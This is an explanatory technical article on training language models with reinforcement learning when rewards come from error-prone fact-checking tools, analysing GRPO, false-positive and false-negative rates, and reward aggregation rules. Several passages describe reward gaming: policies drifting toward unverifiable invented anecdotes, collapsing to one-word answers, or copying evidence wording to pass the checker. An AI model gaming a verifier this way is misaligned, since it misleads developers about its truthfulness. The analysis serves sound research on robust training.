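# Reinforcement learning with noisy rewards when the reward comes from a fact-checking tool

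## Rewards, verifiers and kinds of noise

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely. Developers who want a model to make true claims can use an automatic fact-checking tool as the scorer. These tools sometimes accept false claims and sometimes reject true ones, so the reward is partly wrong, or *noisy*. How much these errors harm training, and whether a mathematical correction can undo the harm, depends on how they arise.

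Suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and answers Warsaw. A fact-checking tool searches the web, finds no conflict between the answer and the pages it retrieves, and returns a reward of 1. For the answer "Paris", the same pages would normally lead to a reward of 0. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models in a similar way in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They stored up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. A larger model then checked each response for contradictions with the most relevant passages, and a single contradiction set the reward to 0. The share of incorrect claims in open-ended writing fell by 39.3%, but the team measured this with another automatic checker, whose errors also affect the figure.

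Other systems give partial credit. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares the all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. An answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim earns 0 under the all-or-nothing reward and 0.9 under the share-based reward, before the latter's bonuses for detail and relevance. The mathematics is simplest for a single claim and a reward of 0 or 1, so that is the case to keep in mind.

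An *honesty verifier* is any automatic tool whose verdict on a response is used to measure or reward truthful or honest assertion. Here it is mostly a fact-checking tool, which checks for truth, and that is not quite the same as honesty. The *true reward*, r*, is the reward the designer intends, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The *observed reward*, r, is the reward the tool gives.

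### From a verdict to a training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Seen as that probability distribution it is a *policy*, and π(y | x) stands for the probability of response y to prompt x. Training changes the model's parameters to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the responses the policy would write. The change follows the gradient, the direction in which that average rises fastest:

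∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The factor ∇ log π(y | x), the *score function*, is the direction that makes response y more likely. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of reward times score function. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive this in two steps in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. First, the expected reward is a sum over all responses of probability times reward, and only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so its gradient is the sum of r · ∇π. This sum has far too many terms to compute. Second, replacing ∇π with the equal quantity π · ∇ log π turns the sum into an average over responses drawn from the policy itself, which a modest sample can estimate. The resulting method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. If the samples come from a slightly different copy of the model, each term needs an extra weight, the ratio of the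 two models' probabilities for that response, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out.

The formula multiplies by the reward and has no term for whether a claim is true, so a false claim that the tool accepts changes the parameters in the same way as a true claim that it accepts.

Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because the score function averages to zero. This follows from the probabilities always summing to 1, which makes the gradient of their sum zero. Practitioners subtract such a number, called a *baseline*, to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

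### Groups of responses and the KL penalty

Most of the work on automatically checked rewards uses GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the loop in four steps: sample a group of responses, score each one, normalize the scores within the group, and take a policy-gradient step with the normalized scores in place of the rewards. The normalized score is the *advantage*:

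Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here std is the standard deviation, and the whole operation is called *group normalization*. An example with four answers to the Curie question has two versions. In the first, the tool judges every answer correctly. In the second, it wrongly rejects the longer true answer, perhaps because every page it found gives "Warsaw, Poland".

| Response | True reward | Advantage, no error | Observed reward, one error | Advantage, one error |
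|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Warsaw, then in the Russian Empire | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Paris | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Kraków | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5 with correct verdicts, but 0.25 and about 0.43 with the error. The one wrong verdict changes all four advantages. Training now discourages the misjudged true answer as strongly as the two false ones, and discourages the false ones less than before.

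When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) note this in *Noise-corrected GRPO* for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. An error by the tool can break such a tie. If all four answers are false and the tool accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it enlarges advantages on prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

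Developers usually start from a model that already writes well, and they want it to stay that way. Many therefore add a *KL penalty*, so that training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood before this training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their larger model. At that weight, a policy that put all its probability on one response which the reference model gave one time in eight would pay about 0.002, against a possible reward of 1. So the restraint can be quite weak, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set β to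 zero and drop the term. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training on automatic checks.) Where the penalty does bind, it slows movement towards falsehoods that the tool accepts and towards truths alike.

### Two error rates and their many names

A tool with a yes-or-no verdict can fail in two ways. The *false-positive rate*, ρ0, is the probability that it accepts a false claim. The *false-negative rate*, ρ1, is the probability that it rejects a true one. Together they fill the *confusion matrix*, the table of probabilities of each verdict given each true value:

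| | Tool accepts (r = 1) | Tool rejects (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| False claim (r* = 0) | ρ0 | 1 − ρ0 |
| True claim (r* = 1) | 1 − ρ1 | ρ1 |

Rewards with more than two levels need a larger table of the same kind. The *signal factor*, J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, is the share of the true reward difference that remains after the noise.

ρ0 is the share of false claims that the tool accepts, not the share of accepted claims that are false. That second share also depends on how many of the policy's claims are true. Suppose a tool has ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, and the policy makes 1,000 claims. If 60% are true, the tool accepts 480 true claims and 40 false ones, so about 8% of the accepted claims are false. If only 20% are true, the same tool accepts 160 true claims and 80 false ones, so a third of the accepted claims are false.

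The symbols ρ0 and ρ1 come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They are the tool's error rates on claims whose true reward is 0 and 1, respectively. Other papers use different letters, or plus and minus signs whose meaning varies. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020), the sign gives the true reward, so e+ is the error rate on good outcomes. In later papers the sign gives the verdict, so ρ+ is the rate of wrong acceptances. Using a formula from one convention with symbols from the other swaps the two rates in the reward correction.

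| Work | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | ρ0 | ρ1 |
| Rad and colleagues | δFP | δFN |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | ρ+ | ρ− |
| Gupta and Joshi | ρ+ | ρ− |
| Wang and colleagues | e− | e+ |

From here on, every formula uses ρ0 and ρ1, whatever the original paper wrote.

### Four kinds of noise

*Symmetric* noise, meaning random errors with ρ0 equal to ρ1, is the easiest to handle. A software fault that inverts one verdict in twenty, whatever the claim, would produce it. Experimenters create it by flipping rewards at random. It is probably rare in real fact-checkers, because the causes of accepting a false claim differ from the causes of rejecting a true one.

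With *asymmetric* noise, the false positive and false negative rates differ, but each stays constant across claims. A tool that requires an explicit supporting sentence might reject 20% of true claims and accept only 3% of false ones, whatever the subject. Unequal rates seem to be normal. Gupta and Joshi collect figures from Cai and colleagues showing that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

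Cai and colleagues split the assumption of constant error rates into two parts. The first is that the rates do not vary with the prompt or the response. The second is that, given whether a response is true, the tool's errors are independent of the policy's random sampling of that response. They note that real verifiers can violate both parts, for instance when a stock phrase makes a wrong answer more likely to pass.

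Noise is *claim-dependent* when the error rates vary with something about the claim other than whether it is true, such as its subject, its vagueness or the available evidence. Whether this variation comes from the prompt or the response matters a good deal.

Errors that depend only on the prompt are the milder case, because all the answers in a GRPO group share a prompt and so face the same two error rates, and the policy cannot switch to a prompt with worse evidence. El Mansouri and colleagues build their theory for this case, treating both rates as functions of the prompt. A search for Marie Curie returns plenty of good pages, but a search for a minor chess player of the 1920s may return only three pages with little detail, and a tool that looks for contradictions will then let more falsehoods through. Chen and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents for roughly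 this reason.

The policy can switch to a different response. A wrong birthplace for Curie conflicts with every biography, but an invented story about her school friends may not conflict with any page the tool retrieved, so it passes if the tool rejects only contradicted claims. Suppose the tool accepts 5% of false claims about dates and places and 60% of false anecdotes. If anecdotes make up a tenth of the policy's false claims, the overall rate at which the tool accepts false claims, ρ0, is 10.5%. If they come to make up half, ρ0 rises to 32.5%, even though the tool hasn't changed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) mainly distinguishes between random noise and systematic errors. Given the correct verdict, random noise doesn't depend on the prompt or the response, and its rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors do depend on the prompt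 and the response, and their rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them.

Even if a fact-checking tool has the same error rate on every claim, the error rate of the reward can depend on the response's length. For example, a tool might check claims one at a time, wrongly reject 5% of true ones independently, and give a response a reward of 1 only if every claim passes. It would then wrongly reject 5% of true answers with one claim and about 40% of true answers with ten.

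*Adversarial* noise has no fixed probabilities, because somebody chooses the errors to mislead the learner. For example, someone could edit the web pages that a fact-checking tool retrieves so that it accepts a chosen falsehood and rejects the truth. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, without any assumption about how the reward is corrupted, every learning agent can be misled. Wang and colleagues describe this as a No Free Lunch theorem. Any guarantee therefore has to assume some restriction on the errors. Response-dependent noise can look adversarial, since training drifts towards the tool's weak spots, but those weak spots stay fixed while the policy changes.

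Symmetric noise is a special case of asymmetric noise, and asymmetric noise is a special case of claim-dependent noise. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) states the second relation for classifiers. A method that handles claim-dependent errors also handles constant ones, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

### Where the ideas come from

The theory began with programs that learn to classify examples from training data in which some labels are wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) reviews the early results. In 2008, Long and Servedio showed that simple linear classifiers trained with a common family of losses can perform close to random guessing, even under symmetric noise. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to correct any loss for asymmetric noise, which this literature calls class-conditional noise. By 2015, others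 had found losses that need no correction when the noise is symmetric. But most methods required the error rates in advance, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls a bottleneck.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem between 2017 and 2020. Everitt and colleagues published the negative result. Wang and colleagues then used the confusion matrix to extend Natarajan's construction to rewards. They proved that Q-learning, a classic algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action, still converges to the optimal policy with the corrected rewards, and they tested the method on control tasks and Atari games. Researchers returned to the problem in 2025, once developers were training language models on automatic checks of mathematics and code and it was clear that the checks were often wrong. That year, Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both adapted the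 label-noise corrections to GRPO.

Little of this work concerns factual claims. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, 46 train a policy, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The corrections also assume that error rates are constant or vary only with the prompt. A fact-checker that depends on what is on the web is unlikely to have such error rates, and the policy it trains can change what it claims. It is therefore an open question which of the guarantees proved for constant error rates hold for a fact-checker.

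## How a fact-checking tool produces a reward, and where it errs

Whether a fact-checker's error rates can be constant depends on how it works. Most such tools are pipelines of language models and a search engine. They split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim to make sense by itself, look for evidence, reach a verdict on each claim and combine the verdicts into one number. Every step can fail, and most of the failures affect some kinds of claim more than others.

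The design goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues released in 2023 to score biographies. It breaks a text into atomic facts, statements that each hold a single piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. In 2024 SAFE extended the approach to other subjects and added steps to resolve vague references and drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could settle and checks them against web search results. MiniCheck, also from 2024, is a family of small models that judge only whether a given document supports a given claim. Tang and colleagues released it with LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 human-labeled datasets of documents and claims.

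VeriScore is still used as a reward. Training needs a score for every response the policy samples, but the original program took about two minutes per response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the program's steps in parallel.

Take a short answer about Marie Curie: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, the fourth of five children. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband and Henri Becquerel, and eight years later she won another, in chemistry. She was a remarkable woman." The birth order is wrong, since she was the youngest. The last sentence is an opinion, and the rest is true.

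### Splitting the answer into claims

A good splitter would return five claims here (birthplace, birth year, birth order and the two prizes) and drop the opinion, but in practice the list varies between runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If the second list omits the birth order, the reward rises even though the answer and the verdicts are the same.

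The list can also contain duplicates and items that aren't claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them as supported. In another, it counted "was a community leader" twice, the second time with a typo. Two of the authors reviewed 300 extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims. Duplicates of true claims raise the reward by lowering the share of false ones. If the splitter returned Curie's birthplace three times, her wrong birth order would be one of seven claims instead of one of five.

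Vague statements are harder to handle because no verdict on them is correct. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The last step of their claim splitter checked that each claim was concrete enough to verify, but three annotators still found 175 claims (9%) impossible to evaluate. Some were value judgements or remarks by the model about its own limits. Others used a relative term with no standard, such as the claim that the Japanese government allocates a "large" budget to scholarships for foreign students. Neither ρ0 nor ρ1 is defined for such claims. A tool that requires support will usually reject them and a tool that looks for contradictions will usually pass them, so the choice of tool determines whether vague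 claims are rewarded.

When off-topic claims are rewarded, the fault lies in a reward that counts only truth. If the answer goes on to describe Warsaw correctly, the tool is right to accept those claims. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that a language model judged irrelevant, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual instructions. Those drops are upper limits on the effect of irrelevant claims, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals.

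### Making each claim readable alone

Before a fact-checking tool can search for evidence, it has to rewrite any claim that depends on context. For example, it has to turn "eight years later she won another" into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". A mistake in the rewriting can make a true claim false. If two people share a name, the search can also return evidence about the wrong one.

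The problem is common in the benchmarks too. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, showed a language model each statement alone, and asked whether anybody could verify it. They dropped about 42% of the examples at this stage, including "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing identifies "this". It isn't clear how much rewriting helps, though. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports that Tang and colleagues found it barely improved verdicts on LLM-AggreFact. But that benchmark supplies the document, so the checker doesn't have to use the claim's wording to search for evidence.

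A tool could instead leave the claim as it is and give the checking model the whole answer for context. Niwa and colleagues tested this on six models, and the four smaller open ones did badly. One of them, LLM-jp-4, marked 54% of the claims as supported when given each claim with the passage that settled it. When also given the question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, despite an instruction in the prompt not to treat the answer as evidence. Annotators had found support for about 53%. So even if LLM-jp-4 accepted every supported claim, it must also have accepted at least 85% of the others. It would have been close to useless as a source of rewards, because it would have rewarded nearly any claim in a fluent answer.

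The two commercial models' scores fell much less. On macro-F1, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.76 to 0.75. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1. It scores each possible verdict by how often the model is right when it gives that verdict and how often it gives that verdict when it should, then averages these scores. Because it combines false positives and false negatives, it can't be used to calculate ρ0 and ρ1.

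### Finding evidence

Almost any search will find enough evidence to check a claim about Curie, but for an obscure person the right page may not exist or may not come up. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one, so limited evidence raises its false-negative rate. If a tool only checks for contradictions, limited evidence raises its false-positive rate instead.

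To measure how much the source of evidence matters, Amatya and colleagues took biography claims that VeriScore had checked against web search and rechecked them against the subject's Wikipedia article, using the same verdict model. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. For the untrained model, the average share of supported claims per response fell from 35% to 14%. Nearly everything that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web, so most of the gap probably comes from evidence missing from the Wikipedia articles. Changing the evidence source affected the scores more than any of the five training methods in the study did. The published results don't show how much larger the gap is for little-known people.

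More pages do not always help. In the Japanese benchmark, each claim had about nine candidate pages on average, and only two claims had none, but annotators still could not settle 559 of the 1,913 claims. Very exact numbers are a typical cause. One example in the guidelines is the claim that Ohtani, the baseball player, was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. A source may well confirm the day but not the minute.

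Recent events cause errors in both directions. The answers to 46% of the questions in the benchmark can change over time (for example, whether Apple's headset has a Formula 1 app). If a developer stores the web pages before training, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did, the tool will keep accepting claims that have stopped being true and rejecting claims that have become true. Niwa and colleagues tried telling the checking model the date of the evidence, which changed macro-F1 by up to 0.063, helping some models and hurting others.

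Common misconceptions are in principle the worst case. If most of the pages a search returns repeat a popular myth, the tool will accept the myth and reject the correction. For such claims, ρ0 and ρ1 can both exceed one half, which makes the signal factor J negative, so the reward favours the falsehood on average.

I expect this to be rare, but neither of the two 2026 evaluations can measure how rare it is. Niwa and colleagues started from misleading information, but they accepted evidence only from 1,397 vetted web domains. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, annotators had to judge only by the retrieved pages, so the audit would count a myth repeated on ten pages as correctly accepted.

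### Reaching a verdict

Evidence can support a claim, refute it or leave it open, but a yes-or-no reward has only two values. Whoever designs the reward must decide which value open cases receive, and this choice can matter more than the quality of the checking model.

Excluding claims that nobody could evaluate, annotators for the Japanese benchmark found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 open, so 32% were open. Suppose that a checker always agrees with the annotators and that open claims are true as often as settled ones. If the checker accepts only supported claims, it will reject 32% of all true claims and accept no false ones. If it rejects only refuted claims, it will accept 32% of all false claims and reject no true ones. Open claims are probably true less often than settled ones, since invented details are likely to end up among them. In that case, accepting only supported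 claims would reject less than 32% of true claims, and rejecting only refuted claims would accept more than 32% of false ones.

Claims that something did not happen need a separate rule, because a tool that requires an explicit supporting passage would reject many of them. For a claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced something, the annotators chose "supported" if no candidate page mentioned an announcement.

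In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) check claims in advance against a Wikipedia index and label each one supported, refuted or neither. They use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that scores claims during reinforcement learning without any search. But the policy will also make claims that the index neither supports nor refutes, and the small model must score those without having seen any labelled examples of them.

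**Misreading the evidence.** Checkers make mistakes even when they have the right document. Godbole and Jia measured how often five checkers, including three MiniCheck models, accepted unsupported claims and rejected supported ones on LLM-AggreFact. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 47% of the unsupported claims and rejected 32% of the supported ones. The largest MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse error rates. The two have the same balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, which the benchmark uses to rank checkers. A developer who chose between them on that figure would not know which kind of error would be more common in the reward. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, but balanced accuracy can hide this difference for any checker.

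The wording of claims explains part of the pattern. In summaries and long answers, the checkers missed about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their two-word sequences with the document, a false-positive rate near 50%. The false claim about Curie's birth order is an error of this sort, because it may differ by one word from a sentence in a biography that calls her "the youngest of five children". A changed digit in a copied sentence would be another, though Godbole and Jia do not report results for numbers separately. The checkers also rejected supported claims more often when the wording was new, so a reward from such a checker favours copying the document's wording.

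Claims that draw on several parts of a document, or on several documents, tend to produce false negatives. Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so they cut long documents into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports all of it. If Curie's two prizes appear in different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim that she won two. Godbole and Jia made the largest MiniCheck model read documents in chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts changed from accept to reject where the cut separated words that the claim used together. Changes from reject to accept stayed below 5%.

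Seo and colleagues found a related weakness on claims that need several steps of reasoning, but they report only macro-F1, given here out of 100. MiniCheck scored 82 on examples from LLM-AggreFact and 59 on CoverBench, a set of complex claims about tables, financial reports and similar material. OpenAI's o1, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 85 and 75 on the same two sets. Training a small checker on artificial multi-step examples raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66, so part of the weakness comes from the training data.

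**VeriScore's error rates.** A tool that has to find its evidence among search results can be wrong more often when it rejects a claim than when it accepts one. In the audit of 300 claims, Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with those of two annotators who worked without seeing them. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected.

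These shares of verdicts can be roughly converted into ρ0 and ρ1. VeriScore accepted about 435 of every 1,000 claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's shares hold there, 13 of the 435 acceptances and 198 of the 565 rejections were wrong. That gives a ρ0 of about 3% (13 of the 380 claims that should have been rejected) and a ρ1 of about 32% (198 of the 620 that should have been accepted).

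Even this figure probably understates the false negatives, because the annotators counted a claim as unsupported when the pages did not settle it. Rejecting a true claim that had no evidence therefore counted as correct. The 198 are only the claims that VeriScore rejected even though the evidence supported them. Niwa and colleagues found the same difficulty. Their six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro-F1 when given only the deciding passage, but between 0.46 and 0.71 when given extracts from up to ten pages, one of which contained that passage.

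**Claims that matter most.** The Japanese benchmark also marks whether a claim answers the question directly or adds background. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 77% of the background claims correctly and 67% of the direct answers. The mix of true, false and open claims does not explain the gap, because it was nearly the same in both groups. Only accuracy is available, so it is unknown whether the models' errors were more often too lenient or too harsh. The same information is missing for *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), a system of language-model agents that tests other models' fact-checking and grades the results. Three professional fact-checkers found 89% of its gradings up to standard, but there is no breakdown of the rest.

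### Errors in the answer key

All these error rates are measured against human labels, which also contain mistakes. Seo and colleagues ran four language models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 11 of which come from LLM-AggreFact. In 344 examples, a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three automatic judges considered sound. Two annotators examined each of these and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The 1,749 examples had already been filtered, so these percentages do not apply to the full benchmarks. The annotators did not check the other 1,405 examples, which may contain more errors.

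In more than a third of the ambiguous cases, the document gave incomplete or indirect information. Others involved a phrase with two readings or depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. About a tenth involved numbers, such as a claim of 1000 when the document gives 1000.3. Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous claims like these may not have a single true reward of 0 or 1.

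The corrections reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported by about a fifth and slightly increased the number labelled supported. Many of the original "unsupported" labels were therefore wrong or doubtful, and a checker that accepted those claims would have been wrongly marked as making false positives. The rates that Godbole and Jia report may be too high for this reason, and they say that they took the labels as accurate. The corrections also changed the checkers' rankings, with MiniCheck dropping from second place to fifth.

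### Combining the verdicts into one number

Suppose that before the last step, the tool has correctly judged five claims in the Curie answer, accepting four and rejecting one. Let S be the number of accepted claims and T the total number of claims.

- The plain fraction, S/T, gives 0.8.
- Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use S/(T + 1), which gives 0.67. They then add a bonus that grows with log(1 + S) and another if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer.
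- VeriScore's usual summary score also measures the answer against an expected number of claims, K. It takes the harmonic mean of S/T and S/K, with S/K capped at 1. With K = 20, the value that Amatya and colleagues used for biographies, the answer gets 0.32.
- If every claim must pass, the answer gets 0.

The extra terms are there because the plain fraction gives a perfect score to an answer with one safe fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a policy rewarded only for factuality learned to give much shorter answers. This would happen even if every verdict were correct. The rules also differ in how wrong verdicts affect the reward, and the plain fraction does well in this respect.

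Let p be the share of an answer's claims that are true, and suppose the tool has the same ρ0 and ρ1 on every claim. A true claim passes with probability 1 − ρ1 and a false one with probability ρ0. The average fraction of accepted claims is then

p(1 − ρ1) + (1 − p)ρ0 = ρ0 + J·p

This is a straight line in p that rises as long as J is positive, so an answer with a larger share of true claims gets a larger reward on average, whatever its length. With a 5% error rate in each direction, the line is 0.05 + 0.9p, and the Curie answer averages 0.77 instead of 0.8. If the errors are independent, they average out over many claims, so the reward varies less for long answers than for short ones.

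The all-claims rule multiplies where the fraction averages. If the errors are independent, an answer with t true claims and f false ones passes with probability

(1 − ρ1)^t · ρ0^f

With the same 5% errors, the two rules compare as follows:

| Claims in the answer | Average fraction, all true | Average fraction, one false | All must pass, all true | All must pass, one false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
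| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 60% | 3% |
| 28 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 24% | 1% |

The answers in the last row are about as long as the biographies in the study by Amatya and colleagues. Under the all-claims rule, every true answer should get a reward of 1, but true answers with 3, 10 and 28 claims get it 86%, 60% and 24% of the time, so the reward favours short answers.

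An advantage of the all-claims rule is that it rarely passes an answer containing a falsehood. An answer with two false claims among ten would pass about once in 600 tries. One false claim in a long answer barely lowers the plain fraction, and this would be true even with a perfect tool.

The false-negative rate makes the all-claims rule hard to use. At the 32% estimated above for VeriScore, a true answer with ten claims would pass only 2% of the time. The rule therefore needs a tool that seldom rejects true claims. A tool that looks only for contradictions rejects fewer of them, but it also accepts more false claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues combined the all-claims rule with this kind of tool, but their checker read the whole response at once, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

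The formula also assumes that errors on different claims are independent, which is often untrue. If a search returns pages about the wrong person, the tool may reject every claim in the answer. If the verdicts in an answer were always either all right or all wrong, a true answer would pass 95% of the time at any length. Pass rates for real tools should fall somewhere between 95% and the rates in the table.

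Godbole and Jia give some evidence of how errors build up in practice. On a set of summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4-turbo and one of the smaller MiniCheck models had the same balanced accuracy. Counting claim by claim, estimates of how much the summarizing systems could still improve were 12 percentage points too low with GPT-4-turbo and 11 points too high with MiniCheck. When a summary counted as correct only if all its claims were, both biases grew, to 18 points too low and 21 points too high.

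A threshold can reverse the effect of length and favour longer texts. *Only Say What You Know* marks a step of reasoning as reliable if the fraction of supported claims in it reaches a set level. If that level is 0.8 and the error rate is again 5%, a true text with ten claims still passes with two wrong rejections, so it passes 99% of the time. A true text with three claims fails after one wrong rejection, so it passes 86% of the time. Dividing the number of accepted claims by T + 1 also favours longer answers, since one accepted claim out of one scores 0.5 and ten out of ten score 0.91. The bonus for detail favours them further.

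Developers need to decide separately how to score an answer with no claims. Under the all-claims rule, such an answer passes unless the developer makes an exception, because it contains no claim that could fail. VeriScore's fraction is undefined for such an answer, and Amatya and colleagues set it to zero. One of their trained models answered most prompts in a single word. Its average fraction on general factual instructions was 0.10 with this convention and 0.78 when they excluded answers with no claims.

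## What random errors do to learning

When a fact-checking tool's error rates are constant, its errors weaken the average training signal without changing the signal's direction, as long as J is positive. Constant rates are unlikely in a fact-checking pipeline, but they are the case the mathematics covers best.

### The average observed reward

The observed reward averages ρ0 for a false claim and 1 − ρ1, which equals ρ0 + J, for a true one. One formula covers both cases:

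E[r | r*] = ρ0 + J · r*

Putting this into the policy gradient gives

E[r · ∇ log π] = ρ0 · E[∇ log π] + J · E[r* · ∇ log π]

The score function averages to zero, so the term with ρ0 vanishes, leaving J times the gradient that a perfect tool would give.

A baseline also removes ρ0 from the individual updates. If a share p of the policy's answers is true, the observed reward averages ρ0 + J·p. Subtracting this average from r leaves J·(r* − p) on average, which is J times the result with a perfect tool.

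So when J is positive, training on average moves the policy the way the designer intended. When J is zero, the tool accepts true and false claims equally often, and the average gradient is zero. When J is negative, training favours false claims. Even a very inaccurate tool can have a positive J. For example, a tool with ρ0 = 0.6 and ρ1 = 0.3 accepts most false claims, but its J is 0.1. The rough rates estimated earlier for VeriScore, 3% and 32%, give a J of about 0.65.

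J can be factored out of the average only if it is the same for every response to the prompt. If J differs only between prompts, as in the theory of El Mansouri and colleagues, each prompt's gradient shrinks by its own factor, and training gives less weight to subjects that the tool judges inaccurately. If J differs between responses to the same prompt, the gradient's direction can also change.

### What the weaker signal costs

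If ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the rates that Cai and colleagues inject by default in their experiments, then J = 0.7. A policy whose answers are true 70% of the time gets an average observed reward of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.59, and one whose answers are true 50% of the time gets 0.45. The more accurate policy still gets the higher average reward, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14.

The number of answers needed to tell two averages apart is proportional to the variance of the rewards divided by the square of the gap between them. The smaller gap therefore multiplies the number of answers needed by 1/J², or about 2. The variance also rises slightly, which brings the overall factor to about 2.2.

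Random errors increase the number of answers needed to compare policies much more when the policies are very accurate. Policies with true accuracies of 98% and 99% have average observed rewards of 0.786 and 0.793, and telling them apart takes about 23 times as many answers as with a perfect tool. This is because the true rewards are nearly always 1 and so hardly vary, whereas the observed rewards still vary a lot.

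Random errors have a similar effect on training, because each gradient estimate contains J times the signal and roughly as much randomness as before. The effect is smaller if the developer samples so many responses that the randomness hardly matters. The policy then moves J times as far per step and needs about 1/J times as many steps, or 1.4 times as many in this example.

### Equal J, different errors

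Symmetric noise with both rates at 0.15 also has J = 0.7, as does a tool that never accepts a falsehood but rejects 30% of truths. These all give the same expected gradient before group normalization, but they reward very different mixes of true and false answers. Suppose only 5% of the policy's answers are true. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the tool accepts true answers that make up 4% of the total and false answers that make up 9.5%, so about 70% of accepted answers are false. With ρ0 = 0 and ρ1 = 0.3, no accepted answers are false.

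The policy can learn even though most rewards go to false answers, because most false answers get no reward. In this example, the average reward is 0.8 for true answers, 0.1 for false ones and 0.135 for all answers together. Subtracting the 0.135 baseline leaves an average of +0.665 for true answers and −0.035 for false ones, exactly 0.7 times the values with a perfect tool.

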